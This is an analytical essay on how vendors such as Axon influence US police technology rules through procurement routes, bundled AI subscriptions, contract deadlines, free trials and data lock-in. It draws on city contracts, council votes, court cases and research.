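# How AI Vendors Shape Public-Sector Rules Through Procurement and Bundled Contracts

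## How public agencies buy AI, and how a purchase can set rules

Public procurement is how a public body chooses a supplier, agrees terms and buys. Government agencies in the United States get most of their artificial intelligence this way, because few can build their own. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities and found that five of the seven could not develop AI themselves. Cities buy AI products ranging from chatbots for residents to gunshot detectors under the same laws and habits they follow when buying pencils and school buses.

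A purchase also brings rules with it. The agency's use policy sets out when and how staff may use a tool, and the supplier's usage terms limit what customers may do with the product. The product's design also determines a lot without any written rule, such as what gets recorded and whether only the supplier's software can read the data.

Suppliers can affect an agency's rules in several ways. A low price, or one price for a bundle of products, can lead officers to start using a tool before anyone has written a policy for it. Data stored in a supplier's own format can make leaving so expensive that the agency accepts terms it dislikes. A product's design can determine what staff do by default. Suppliers, or firms that specialise in policy drafting, can write the policy text. Contract terms can bar an agency from disclosing or inspecting things it otherwise would.

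### Routes into an agency

The textbook way to buy AI is through open competition. The agency publishes a request for proposals, companies submit them, and staff compare them. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to pick three companies for live demonstrations. The agency then negotiates terms, such as who pays if someone sues the city for bias. Procurement officers, lawyers and IT specialists all see the product during this process, and in some cities the council votes on every contract.

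Even on this route, IT reviewers usually ask whether software is secure, easy to use and compatible with existing systems, but seldom whether a predictive tool's predictions are accurate. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could try systems behind a vendor's paywall, and three of the interviewees regretted their terms once harms appeared.

In a sole-source purchase there is no competition, because the agency declares that only one supplier can meet its need. What escapes review is the comparison with rivals, so a lot hangs on who writes the justification. Sometimes it is the supplier. Under the City of Fulshear's *Agreement for Sole Source Proprietary Product and Service* (2024), a Texas city bought in-car cameras from Axon, the dominant US maker of stun guns and police body cameras, and Axon supplied the exhibit on the proprietary nature of its own product. (The same passage mentions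 a review of the market for a different company's cameras, possibly text left over from another agreement.)

In an earlier case, a company openly argued for this route. Representatives of Axon, then called Taser International, emailed police officials in Richmond, Virginia, to point out a state exemption for goods that only one source could practicably supply. Elizabeth Joh's *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* (2017) recounts that Richmond signed a no-bid contract worth $2.4 million in December 2015. Other companies also sold body cameras, and New York's police chose a rival's the following year, partly because of cost.

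In cooperative purchasing, one public body runs a competition and others buy on the resulting contract. Sourcewell, a Minnesota government cooperative, advertised for proposals in August 2023 and awarded Axon a contract in February 2024. In December 2024, the purchasing agent of the City of San Diego (2025) certified that the contract met the city's own code. The village attorney in Bartlett, Illinois, made a similar check of two earlier Sourcewell contracts. Both checks concerned whether the bidding was lawful, and neither was in itself a review of how officers would use the equipment.

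The equipment can vary widely. Sourcewell's *Axon Enterprise* page lists interview-room systems, evidence storage and software integrations under a single contract, and the City of Lake City used the same 2023 solicitation as San Diego to buy drone-based video surveillance. The contracts can also last for years. The City of Dallas' *Resolution for Police Equipment* (2022) authorised ten years of cameras, stun guns, cloud storage and software from Axon in a single council vote.

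Agencies have sensible reasons for buying this way. Lake City's manager cited economy and saving resources, and speed is the main selling point in Sourcewell's *Fast-track law enforcement procurement*. The police chief of Nixa, Missouri, told the council in a memo attached to the city's *Resolution No. 2024-01* (2023) that the cooperative agreement allowed "bypassing the need for a formalized bid procedure". The pressure for speed does not always come from the police. In Tumwater, Washington, a councilmember asked why the department had not simply used the state's contract for cameras, and the chief defended taking the time to compare systems. But Johnson and colleagues found that cities buying on someone else's contract often did not renegotiate its terms, so the AI clauses that some of them had drafted for their own contracts never applied.

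Agencies also acquire AI by adding it to contracts they have already signed. Sometimes the addition costs extra and goes back to elected officials for approval. Troy, Michigan, approved about $1.5 million of Axon cameras and stun guns in June 2021. Fifteen months later, Bruner, Maleszyk and colleagues (2022), in *Standard Purchasing Resolution 4*, asked the council to add licence-plate reading to the in-car cameras. An agency may also add AI when it renews a contract. When the body-camera contract in Lawrence, Kansas, was expiring, city staff proposed merging several Axon agreements into one that would also include Fusus, software that links a department's information systems (City of Lawrence, 2024).

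Often, though, the new function comes with a software update, without a vote. Two people Johnson and colleagues interviewed described vendors that refused to let the city opt out of new AI features. Six had struggled to disable AI features in software that was essential to their cities. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker.

Small purchases and gifts can avoid all of these checks. Below a threshold that differs from city to city, employees may buy with a government card and accept the vendor's terms. The threshold is meant to reserve scrutiny for risky projects, but price is a poor measure of risk for a free transcription tool that sends residents' conversations to a company. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) likewise describes AI features entering existing systems through subscriptions and philanthropic donations without triggering review. Some cities have closed the gap,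 and one in the interviews sends even donations through central procurement. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities through such routes. They base this on interviews in seven mostly large cities, found through personal contacts, and not on a count of purchases, but no one they interviewed seems to have thought the formal route typical.

### Who normally makes the rules

Several public bodies and officials help govern how police use technology. State legislatures pass statutes. By 2017, for example, California, Virginia, Minnesota, Washington and Utah required warrants for certain phone trackers. City councils control budgets, and some must approve surveillance equipment before the police acquire it, as Seattle's has had to since 2013. Police chiefs set department policy, such as rules on when officers must switch on their cameras. Prosecutors decide which cases to bring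 and what evidence to present in court. Legislators, sheriffs and most chief prosecutors are directly elected, while a police chief usually answers to an elected mayor.

Suppliers can approach any of them. They can lobby legislators, offer a council a price, give a chief a demonstration or a draft policy, and ask a prosecutor to sign a secrecy agreement. They have the most opportunity where no one has made a rule yet, which is common in this field. *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance* (Friedman and Citron, 2024) describes police and private companies gathering personal data together "largely in a regulatory vacuum".

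*Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) examines how such a vacuum arises. Seattle's council approved the police department's acquisition of drones without understanding what it was approving. "We didn't even know we owned drones," one member said. Oakland's council spent about two minutes reviewing a proposed centre to network the city's surveillance systems. Crump, however, blames federal money. One homeland-security programme alone awarded $9.9 billion between 2003 and 2014, and the grants did not require local elected officials to help choose what to buy or anyone to write a use policy. A missing rule is therefore weak evidence of a supplier's influence, even where the supplier profits from the gap.

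### Joh's case for "undue influence"

Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, focused on the suppliers. She uses "undue influence" to mean a vendor's commercial self-interest that "overrides principles of accountability and transparency normally governing the police". She bases her argument on three kinds of product.

The most striking example is the stingray, a suitcase-sized device that imitates a cellphone tower so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity and location. When the Harris Corporation, which dominated the market, applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for certification in 2010, it asked the regulator to keep all information about the devices confidential, to protect trade secrets and stop criminals from learning to evade them. At Harris's request, the FCC also required that only law enforcement and public safety officials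 buy the devices, and that state and local agencies coordinate with the FBI beforehand. In practice, this meant signing nondisclosure agreements. Baltimore's 2011 agreement barred the police from giving any information about the equipment in a court case without the FBI's written approval. If the FBI asked, the city had to seek dismissal of a case rather than disclose the information.

The secrecy affected criminal cases. In St. Louis, prosecutors dropped more than a dozen charges against three robbery defendants the day before an officer was due to testify about the suspected use of a stingray, though they denied that the testimony was the reason. A Baltimore detective testified in 2015 that his department had used the devices 4,300 times since 2007. For years, judges could not decide whether police needed a warrant to use them, because they did not know police were doing so. When a Maryland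 appeals court considered the question in *State v. Andrews* (2016), it held that the police had needed a warrant and wrote that the secrecy "obstructs the court's ability to make the necessary constitutional appraisal".

Joh holds Harris most responsible for the delay in the law, but her evidence is mixed. The Baltimore agreement was with the FBI, and the US Marshals Service asked two Florida departments to keep quiet about a stingray it had lent them. Federal agencies had their own reasons for secrecy and might well have imposed it on a device from any maker. Tucson, Arizona, is a clearer example of a vendor imposing secrecy, because in 2010 the city promised Harris directly that it would disclose nothing without the company's written consent.

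Body camera makers influence policy through design choices that look technical, such as whether a camera signals that it is recording or saves the seconds before an officer presses the button. When police in Charlotte, North Carolina, shot Keith Scott in 2016, an officer's camera had kept the thirty seconds before he switched it on, but without sound, so nobody could check what the officers had said. Taser then held about three-quarters of the US market. Joh argues that where one company dominates and lawmakers are slow, the company's design choices become the de facto policy. A 2015 survey of seventy large agencies offers some support, since a common complaint was that the choice of vendor was driving technology decisions. That doesn't show the agencies wanted different designs. A department might have chosen to leave out the sound anyway, to keep officers' private talk from being recorded.

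Her last group is big-data software, where the issue is who has access to the formulas and data. Beware gave police officers threat scores for people when they responded to a call. Its maker treated the formula as a trade secret, so the officers did not know how the scores were produced. ShotSpotter, which locates gunshots by sound, regarded the resulting data as its property. Cities could pay for the data, but few did, perhaps partly because they were confused about what they already owned.

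### Heydari's reply to the public/private divide

*The Private Role in Public Safety* (Heydari, 2022) accepts much of this but doubts that private influence is itself the problem. Heydari, then director of the Policing Project at New York University, sorts that influence into three forms. Government can pay for goods and services; it can draw on private resources, as when a charitable foundation buys surveillance equipment for the police or shop owners share their camera feeds; or private people can set the agenda, most simply by calling 911. Heydari argues that influence this broad is unavoidable and in itself neither good nor bad. For example, companies such as Lexipol write police department policies that are legally adequate but do little for reform, while other private groups train officers to defuse confrontations.

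Public bodies also have the faults that critics find in companies. Police departments withhold disciplinary records and body-camera footage without any vendor's help, and most sheriffs and prosecutors run unopposed. An earlier essay, Heydari's *Understanding Police Reliance on Private Data*, credits companies with some gains in openness, such as the audit trails that Axon builds into its cameras. The 2022 article proposes "parity", which means regulating the harm regardless of who causes it. For instance, a council would approve large donations to the police just as it approves the budget.

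Heydari also suggests that contracting out may be the most democratically accountable form of private influence, because the government keeps some control through the contract. Joh's stingray cases fit that view poorly, because the agreements in those cases silenced the police. The interviews by Johnson and colleagues also fit it poorly, because cities frequently accepted the vendor's terms or another government's contract unchanged. Contracting gives a public body control only if it negotiates the terms. Heydari comes close to Joh on one point. The earlier essay urges lawmakers to look first at the companies with the closest financial ties to the police, because those companies have the least reason to push back.

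### Telling influence from advice

Vendors know their products better than their customers do, and some of what they tell an agency should change its rules. One city in the interviews refined its policy on autonomous drones after the vendor disclosed where the technology performed poorly. Ordinary expertise like this improves a decision the agency still makes for itself.

Persuasion is different because the supplier wants a particular answer. It is legitimate so long as the agency can check the claims and refuse, but agencies often have trouble checking them. Rosamunde Van Brakel, a surveillance researcher, told a House of Lords committee that police departments frequently lack the expertise to understand what companies are promising, according to Computer Weekly's *Procuring law enforcement tech needs greater scrutiny*. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, gives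 vendors a standard factsheet to fill in, but *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) finds that agencies still struggle to interpret the answers. A privacy specialist in one of the seven cities said her office could ask for a model's accuracy statistics but had no idea what counted as good.

Dependence begins when an agency would prefer another rule but is not in a position to insist on it. Joh described to the same committee how a department can become dependent by accepting free body cameras for a year. By the end, it has so much footage in the company's system that it must keep using the company's software. Capture goes further, and here means that an agency has stopped separating its own interest from the supplier's. The term comes from the study of regulators who end up serving the industry they oversee. The Baltimore police, who put a secrecy agreement ahead of their duties to a court, were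 closer to dependent than captured, because they had accepted the agreement as a condition of getting the device. Proving capture would require showing that they no longer weighed the agreement against those duties at all.

Most of these cases can be sorted by asking whether the agency would have adopted the rule if the supplier had no stake in it. The city would have adopted the drone policy anyway, because an independent engineer with the same facts would have led it to the same decision. For the cities that asked to opt out of AI features and were refused, the answer is plainly no. Tucson probably would not have made its promise to Harris either, at least not the part that gave the company a veto over disclosure. Baltimore's promise is harder to judge because of the FBI's involvement.

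Nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the supplier, so any judgment about the supplier's influence has to rely on records and comparisons. A rule is less likely to have come from the supplier if it predates the purchase or if similar agencies with other suppliers also adopted it. Emails and drafts can show who proposed the wording. A recorded refusal is stronger evidence because it shows what the agency wanted before it gave in. Without such evidence, the supplier's influence is only possible or alleged.

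The question here is where a rule came from, not whether it is a good one. A company that sells audit logs stands to gain from a rule that requires them, and the public may be better off too. An agency can also write a bad rule on its own, as Heydari argues about police departments that hide their own records.

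## Bundled subscriptions: how pricing brings AI into an agency

Axon started out selling stun guns, which a police department bought once and replaced every few years. It now sells subscriptions. The first version of its Officer Safety Plan cost $99 per user a month and covered a Taser, a body camera and software for managing evidence, according to a late-2025 profile of the company from the City University of New York. More expensive versions add virtual-reality training and Fusus, which shows video from many cameras in one place. The most expensive option costs $549 per user a month and comes with the AI Era Plan, an add-on that includes Draft One, a program that drafts police reports from body-camera audio.

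Agencies negotiate, so they pay different prices. The sheriff's office in Clackamas County, Oregon, wanted to merge several five-year Axon contracts into one ten-year contract worth $21.1 million. The papers for the county commissioners' vote, *Approval of a Governmental Contracting Addendum with Axon Enterprise* (2025), include Axon's quote, which lists three prices for each plan.

| Per user, per month | Parts bought separately | List price of the plan | Price for Clackamas |
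|---|---|---|---|
| Officer Safety Plan 7 Premium | $635.10 | $414.21 | $314.13 |
| AI Era Plan | $302.89 | $238.92 | $211.93 |
| Both | $937.99 | $653.13 | $526.06 |

The rate for the AI plan would hold until November 2035, but the contents of the plan can change. Axon told customers in its *AI Era Plan Q4 2025 Update* (2025) that they could now use Brief One, which summarises transcripts of recordings. Two more tools were due the next quarter: one that suggests labels for evidence, and an assistant that answers officers' questions about their department's policies. In effect, an agency pays one fee for Axon's current AI products and any the company adds later. But Axon doesn't promise to add any. It warns in the same update that it alone decides on features, timing and pricing, and that customers should not rely on the roadmap when deciding what to buy. Software companies often give such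 warnings, but they matter more when the customer is signing for ten years.

Axon's annual recurring revenue, meaning its income from subscriptions of all kinds, reached $1.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025, up from $850 million a year earlier. Josh Isner, the company's president, calls Draft One the fastest-adopted product in its history. Neither claim shows how much agencies spend on AI, and an agency that received Draft One as part of a plan might count as an adopter even if few of its officers use it. In the Clackamas quote, however, the AI plan accounts for $5.85 million of the total, or 28%, which is more than the in-car cameras and their licence-plate readers.

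### What the AI costs inside a bundle

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells cameras for 100 per officer, AI report-writing for 40, and both together for 110. A police department that needs the cameras anyway will compare 100 with 110, so adding the AI costs it 10 per officer instead of 40.

Now suppose a rival sells only AI report-writing, which costs it 25 per officer to provide. To match the bundle, the rival would have to charge 10 and lose 15 per officer. If it charges 25, the department should choose it only if its product is worth at least 15 more than the first company's. The rival has to make up for the whole discount of 30 with one product, while the first company spreads it over two.

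The bundle also draws in departments that barely want AI. A department that thinks AI reports are worth 15 per officer would not pay 40 for them, or 25 for the rival's, but it will pay 10 to get them in the bundle.

This depends on the first company's dominance of the camera market. If another maker sold equally good cameras for 80, a department could combine them with the rival's AI and pay 105, less than the price of the bundle. Axon already dominated the US body-camera market when Joh wrote in 2017.

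A company may also have reason to bundle when it has no rival to shut out. Take two departments, again invented. One values cameras at 100 and AI at 10, and the other values them at 70 and 40. If the company sells the products separately, it earns the most by charging 70 for cameras and 40 for AI. Both departments buy cameras, only one buys AI, and the company takes in 180. If it sells them only as a package for 110, both departments buy it and the company takes in 220. The package brings in more because both departments value it at 110, even though they value each product differently. Software is especially easy to sell this way because an extra user usually adds little cost.

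Antitrust lawyers distinguish harmful bundling from ordinary discounting by subtracting the whole discount from the price of the contested product and comparing the remainder with what that product costs the seller. In the first example, subtracting the discount of 30 from the AI's price of 40 leaves 10. If the AI costs the seller 5 per officer, the seller still makes money on it and the rival is less efficient. If it costs the seller 20, even a rival with the same costs would lose money matching the price.

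The Clackamas quote fits the example only in part. The AI is far from free, and Axon discounted it less than the equipment, taking 11% off the list price compared with 24% for the safety plan. But the seller decides which line gets the discount. The quote also includes many free items, such as 230 new body cameras with a list price of $899 each and drone-detection software that would cost about $1 million over the ten years. If the county got those items only because it took the AI plan, the AI cost it less than $5.85 million. The commissioners could only have found out by asking for a second quote without the AI.

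### What agencies gain

The sheriff's office told the commissioners that a bundled, long-term plan would save an estimated $14 million compared with standard retail prices. That figure assumes the county would otherwise buy every part separately, at prices Axon sets. The saving is smaller but still considerable when compared with the plans' list prices, at $5.7 million, or about a fifth.

Bundles also make budgets easier to plan. The Clackamas contract would cost $2.4 million every year from its third year, and the price includes four rounds of replacement body cameras, so the sheriff would not have to ask for money each time the old ones wore out. An agency that buys a limited plan instead can outgrow it. In December 2023, police in Whitewater, Wisconsin, bought limited storage from Axon because it was cheaper than an unlimited plan. The City of Whitewater's *Axon Body Camera Contract* (2026)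 recounts that an Axon representative told the department in March that it was significantly over the limit.

A fixed price is a good deal if prices would otherwise have risen. It may make sense for storage, since police keep recording more video. It seems to make less sense for AI, because a product worth $212 a month in 2025 could be cheap or obsolete well before 2035.

The last advantage is that the tools work together. Staff at the City of Fresno recommended drones that Axon sells with a partner, Skydio, partly because the drones connect directly to Fusus and to Axon's evidence system, Evidence.com, both of which the city already used. Staff had looked at other drone suppliers and decided that they did not meet the city's needs. Integration helps an officer on the way to a call, who can see the drone's video in a familiar system. But it also gives Axon an advantage in each later purchase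 that it did not have in the first.

### One vote for many tools

A single item on the Clackamas agenda covered Tasers, body cameras, in-car cameras with licence-plate readers, drones, drone-detection radar, virtual-reality headsets, a records system, Fusus and the AI plan. Sheriff Angela Brandenburg's covering memo mentions Tasers, cameras and "related equipment, services, training and software", but not AI. The delivery schedule lists items as minor as five Taser cleaning kits, but it lists the AI only as 230 copies of an "AI software license" and some professional services, without naming a product.

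This was the sheriff's memo, so Axon isn't to blame for the omission. The commissioners also had a briefing the day before the meeting, where someone may have explained the AI. Still, a resident who read only the summary would not have learned that the county was about to spend nearly $6 million on the AI.

The county did insist on some terms of its own, in an addendum that overrides Axon's agreement wherever the two conflict. The addendum puts Oregon's public-records law ahead of any duty of secrecy. It also lets the county leave for any reason on 30 days' notice, though the memo mentions only the right to leave if funding fails. That exit makes the ten-year term much less binding than it seems. But the addendum is a standard form that the county last revised in April 2019, and none of its eighteen clauses is about AI.

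Little Rock, Arkansas, instead gave Axon's AI tool for 911 call-takers its own agenda item, which listed a price of up to $181,960 for three years and described what the AI does, including live transcription and translation. A member of the city's board could vote against the tool without affecting body cameras. In Clackamas, a commissioner who objected only to the AI would have had to hold up the whole contract or get it rewritten.

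The difference grows after the vote. If Little Rock wants a second AI tool, someone has to ask for the money. When Axon adds a tool to the AI Era Plan, the agency has already paid, so elected officials have no new spending to approve. The police can leave the tool switched off until they have a policy for it, but only if Axon lets them, and Johnson and colleagues found vendors that refused such requests from cities. A local law can require approval regardless of cost, as Seattle's does for surveillance equipment. Without such a law, the decision about each new tool passes from elected officials to the people who run the software.

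### Deadlines, delayed bills and free trials

Axon's quote to Clackamas expired on November 13, 2025, the day the commissioners met to vote. If the commissioners had wanted another month to ask about the AI, the county would have needed a new quote or an extension. Axon may have chosen the date simply to fit the meeting.

Clackamas County's first payments were also low. It would pay $291,480 in the first year and $1.4 million in the second, before the payments rose to $2.4 million. Savannah, Georgia, has a similar schedule. Its *Axon Contract Consolidation* sets aside $1.5 million for 2027 and $2.8 million a year after that. Clackamas had ordinary reasons for its schedule, since it was getting credit for its old contracts and its payments would rise when a new cycle of the tax that funds them began. But low early payments also mean that the officials who approve a contract see only a small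 part of its cost in the current budget.

Fitchburg, Wisconsin, had the most open argument about a deadline. Its police wanted a seven-year, $1.8 million package from Axon that included licence-plate readers, drones, Fusus and new cameras. Axon offered a discount of more than $710,000 if the council approved the deal before December 1, 2026, according to Madison365's *The Fitchburg council will vote Tuesday on funding* (2026). Critics called this "high pressure sales techniques", and a city advisory committee on equity recommended rejecting the proposal. The police replied that the city had grown much faster than their staff, and that Axon's system protected privacy better than the one from Flock, the plate-reader company the city had dropped.

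John Fournelle, a Fitchburg resident of 34 years, complained that people had attended earlier hearings without knowing that the package was on the agenda. He added that the discounts did not settle whether the city needed the technology (Focal News, *Fitchburg Council Rejects 2026 Budget Amendment With $1.8M Surveillance Package*, 2026). He's right about that, although a discount legitimately affects when a city should buy something it has already decided it needs.

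The council had postponed the matter once before it voted on November 10. The result was five to three, one vote short of the two-thirds majority needed to change the 2026 budget. Less than an hour later, the same five members put money for the project into the 2027 budget, where five votes were enough. Focal News' *Fitchburg Council Blocks $1.8M Police Surveillance Package* (2026) notes that any contract must still come back to the council. Axon may therefore have lost a quick sale because of the deadline. If the police had waited for the 2027 budget, their five votes would have been enough the first time.

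A free trial can let an agency start using a product without budgeting for it. Joh's example was a year of free body cameras, and a newer one comes from Los Angeles. In September 2026, the city's Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the police department, approved a three-month trial of licence-plate cameras on streetlights. Axon would pay for the trial. City officials said it did not need the city council's approval, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026).

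Two council members, Hugo Soto-Martinez and Marqueece Harris-Dawson, asked the council to take up the matter anyway, mainly so that the public could learn about the privacy rules and members could question the police. The council first voted to delay the trial to review those rules, as *Los Angeles Delays LAPD License Plate Reader Pilot Program Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reported. On October 27 it voted 9–6 to veto the trial, but a veto needed ten votes, so the trial went ahead (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*).

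The majority lost in both cities. Three opponents were enough to stop the purchase in Fitchburg because the police needed money from the current budget. The Los Angeles trial would go ahead unless the council overturned it, so six supporters were enough to save it. A supplier that can offer its product free has a good chance of getting a vote like the one in Los Angeles, or of avoiding a vote.

The trial was the smaller of two Axon deals before the Los Angeles commissioners that day. They also voted 3–0 for a ten-year, $235 million contract covering more than 1,600 patrol-car cameras, thousands of body cameras, Tasers, cloud storage and Draft One, which the department plans to introduce in phases from January. *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026) reported that this contract was also going to the council. Police officials said the Axon contract would serve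 as the template for all their plate-reader suppliers, and that they had tightened their rules on keeping and sharing data. If it does, terms agreed with one company will become the starting point for its competitors. That could help the public if the terms are strict, but it makes the council's review of this contract more important.

### Asking for changes

Councils can also use the size of a bundle as leverage, since the supplier has a lot to lose. A $6 million contract in Covington, Kentucky, stalled in August 2026 while the city planned a public forum, according to Granger's *No vote on Covington Axon contract, city to host public forum* (2026). Sacramento's council went further on November 17, 2026. As dozens of people protested outside, it approved a $17.7 million renewal subject to conditions proposed by Councilmember Lisa Kaplan, who argued that the city need not take a supplier's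 master contract "just because it's given to us".

Wu (2026), in *Sacramento's $17.7M Axon contract buys body cameras, AI video tools*, lists the conditions. The city must own all data that Axon's cameras collect and opt out of letting Axon use it to train AI. Axon's system may not share data with other agencies or federal authorities by default, without a verified investigation. The city must also delete camera data automatically after a set number of days, though the council had not settled how many. Police policy at the time allowed data to be kept for up to two years.

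These are real changes to the rules, and they came from an elected official during a purchase. They weren't final, because the city still had to negotiate them with Axon, and the contract would return to the council if the company refused. Most of them concern camera footage and licence plates, as did much of the debate in Fitchburg and Los Angeles. When one vote covers a dozen tools, the most controversial tool tends to dominate the debate, and software used inside the police station gets less attention.

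On the same day as Sacramento's vote, the council in San Angelo, Texas, voted 6–0 to approve an eight-year, $8.8 million Axon contract that included body cameras, drones, licence-plate readers and AI-assisted report drafting. Members asked about the length of the term, the lack of competing bids and what would happen if grants fell through. According to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Council Approves $8.8M Axon Public Safety Technology Contract* (2026), Police Chief Travis Griffith answered that the long term would lock in prices while storage costs were rising, and that the city would own its data and could leave if it later found the technology inappropriate. The article reports no changes to the deal.

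Griffith said the department had not sought competing bids because it was already under contract with Axon. That's an understandable reason for cameras and storage, but it doesn't explain why the department sought no bids for the fixed licence-plate readers, which account for $517,210 of the total. San Angelo was getting its readers from Flock under a contract due to expire in February 2027, and the Axon package would replace about 30 Flock readers with 20 of Axon's. The council approved the switch without seeing a competing price.

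## Data lock-in: why agencies find it hard to leave a supplier

San Angelo's police chief assured the council that the city could leave Axon if it later found the technology inappropriate. Even if the contract allows that, leaving would still mean moving the data, retraining the officers and replacing whatever stopped working. An agency is locked in when these switching costs are so high that it stays with a supplier despite better or cheaper alternatives.

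### When leaving pays

An agency that cares only about money should leave if its yearly saving, times the number of years it would enjoy that saving, exceeds the switching cost. Say the current supplier charges P a year, a rival charges R for an equally good product, the agency looks n years ahead, and switching costs C. The agency should leave when

(P − R) × n > C

The most the current supplier can charge before the agency leaves is therefore R + C/n.

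Suppose, with invented numbers, that a police department pays $1 million a year for cameras and evidence storage, and a rival offers the same for $850,000. Switching would cost $1.2 million: $500,000 to move old footage and check that it arrived intact, $400,000 to retrain officers, and $300,000 to reconnect other software. Over five years the lower price would save only $750,000, so the department stays. Its supplier could raise the price to $1.09 million a year, 28% above the rival's, before switching would save the department money over those five years.

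The result depends heavily on how far ahead the department looks. Over ten years it would save $1.5 million, so it should leave even at today's price. A sheriff who faces re-election in two years may reasonably consider a shorter period. A rival can also pay part of the cost. If it moved the old footage for free, C would fall to $700,000 and the department would gain by leaving even over five years. However, the formula omits the risk that the rival will raise its own price too once the department has moved, which favours the current supplier.

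### Where the costs come from

Stored evidence is probably the largest cost of changing body-camera suppliers. Police have to keep footage for as long as a case may need it, which can mean decades for a serious crime. A department that buys another company's cameras must either move its old footage or keep paying the old supplier to store it, and the archive grows every day. Joh argues in *Police Surveillance Machines* that companies earn little from the cameras themselves. The profit comes from subscriptions to the platform that holds the footage, which few departments could store securely on their own.

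Video files are fairly easy to copy, but it is harder to move the metadata that records who filmed each video, which case it belongs to, and who has opened or edited it. If that history is lost in the move, a prosecutor may struggle to show that nobody altered the footage. A digital fingerprint called a hash can prove that a file is unchanged. But under some systems the supplier stores the hash as well, according to *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* (Stanley and Yu, 2026), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against much police surveillance. A department leaving such a supplier would need that company's cooperation to take the hashes with it.

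Products from the same company may also depend on one another. Three local governments suing Axon allege that its body cameras work only with its own evidence software, so a department can't replace one and keep the other. They also allege that a department must use Axon's body-camera system to get data from its Tasers into its evidence software. A federal judge summarised these claims in *In re Axon VieVu Antitrust Litigation* without ruling on whether they are true (Kirsch, 2025).

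Links to other companies' software add to the cost of switching suppliers. When a dispatcher logs a call, for instance, a link can pass the details to the software that displays nearby cameras. A new supplier has to rebuild these links or persuade the other companies to do it.

An agency that leaves its licence-plate reader supplier mainly risks losing access to other agencies' cameras. Flock told Axios that it has more than 120,000 cameras across the country (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). If neighbouring departments share their Flock searches, a department that leaves may lose track of a car once it crosses the city line. Stanley and Yu argue that this rewards the company with the most customers and pushes the market towards monopoly. The effect can also work against the company, because each agency that leaves makes the network less useful to the rest.

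Finally, a supplier can control a device that connects to its cloud even after selling it. Stanley and Yu warn that a company could disable a customer's cameras in a dispute, though they cite no case of this happening to a police department. Their example of such control is that IPVM, which researches security products, can't simply buy a Flock camera and test it, because Flock controls the camera's deployment through the cloud. Without independent tests, an agency has trouble judging whether a rival's product is as good as the one it already uses.

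Remote control can also help an agency follow the law. Flock Safety (2026) told California police that it had upgraded its sharing settings between March and June 2025 to make it easier to comply with state law. Without remote control, each department would have had to make such changes itself.

### Who holds the encryption keys

Axon and Flock both want to provide what Stanley and Yu call an "operating system for police departments", meaning the software that a department's other tools depend on. If it held the encryption keys, a company in that position could read an enormous amount of sensitive data, including the names of people police investigated but never charged.

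Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. With end-to-end encryption, a police station could encrypt its footage before uploading it and keep the only key, so the company storing the footage could not view it. Flock instead stores its data with Amazon and uses Amazon's service to manage the keys. Stanley and Yu say this makes it harder for outsiders or unauthorised Flock employees to access the data, but only a promise prevents Amazon from reading it. They know less about Axon's arrangements.

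The FBI's security policy advises against giving a cloud provider the encryption keys to criminal-justice data, but permits it because some agencies can't reasonably manage the keys themselves. Stanley and Yu accept that few police departments should become experts in storing data, and that a large company will usually protect it better than a department would.

Most of the abuses they warn about are hypothetical, such as a company looking up its critics or deleting evidence against itself. Axon says it won't access data without a customer's explicit permission, and Flock says its employees do so only in controlled, audited circumstances. But a resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, obtained public records indicating that Flock employees regularly watched live video from the company's cameras, including some at a Jewish community centre's pool and gymnastics area. A customer that doesn't hold the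 keys would struggle to detect this kind of access.

An ownership clause may entitle an agency to a copy of its data, but it doesn't prevent a company that holds the encryption keys from reading it. The discussion in Douglas County, Colorado, focused on ownership and missed this. A sheriff's official told county commissioners that the office did not own its Flock data, whereas Axon would give it ownership and was "not harboring it in their cloud". Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, replied in Axios' *Flock CEO says DCSO will regret swap* (2026) that every Flock customer owns its data. Stanley and Yu note that Axon says it stores customer data in Amazon's cloud.

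Who holds the encryption keys also affects how easily an agency can leave a supplier. An agency that encrypts its own files can store them with any company, which makes storage easier to replace. But end-to-end encryption prevents the supplier from searching the files, translating them or running AI on them, so the agency would have to run such tools on its own computers. If it wants to use the supplier's AI, it has a good reason to hand over the keys, and then it depends on the same company for both storage and analysis.

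### Taking the analysis along

Some software produces new information from an agency's records, and a supplier may be less willing to hand over that information than the records themselves. The New York Police Department faced this problem in 2017 when it tried to replace Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir's software took in arrest records, parking tickets and license-plate scans, then graphed connections between people and crimes. The department had built its own system, Cobalt, from IBM products and in-house software, and considered it cheaper than Palantir, which was charging $3.5 million a year as of 2015.

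In February 2017 the department asked Palantir for a copy of the analysis and a key for translating it into Cobalt's format. BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Palantir delivered a file in May but refused to explain how to translate it, because that would expose its intellectual property. The department then asked Palantir to translate it. The next file was readable, but the police found only the data they had entered themselves.

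Palantir denied withholding anything and said customers could always get their data and analysis in an open format. Its worry about intellectual property may have been genuine, since the structure of an analysis can reveal how the software produced it, but it also had a commercial reason to refuse. Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD’s Lack of Transparency* cites Palantir's contract with New York's finance department, which barred the department from exporting the company's "technical data". The police may have agreed to similar terms, but this is a guess based on the finance department's contract.

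Route Fifty's *NYPD struggles to move crime analysis from Palantir to home-grown system* (2017) described the NYPD's dispute with Palantir as still unresolved in July. The police could keep viewing the old analysis in Palantir's software, without upgrades or support, but detectives would have had to switch between two systems. The department decided to leave anyway and, unlike most police departments, could afford to build a replacement first.

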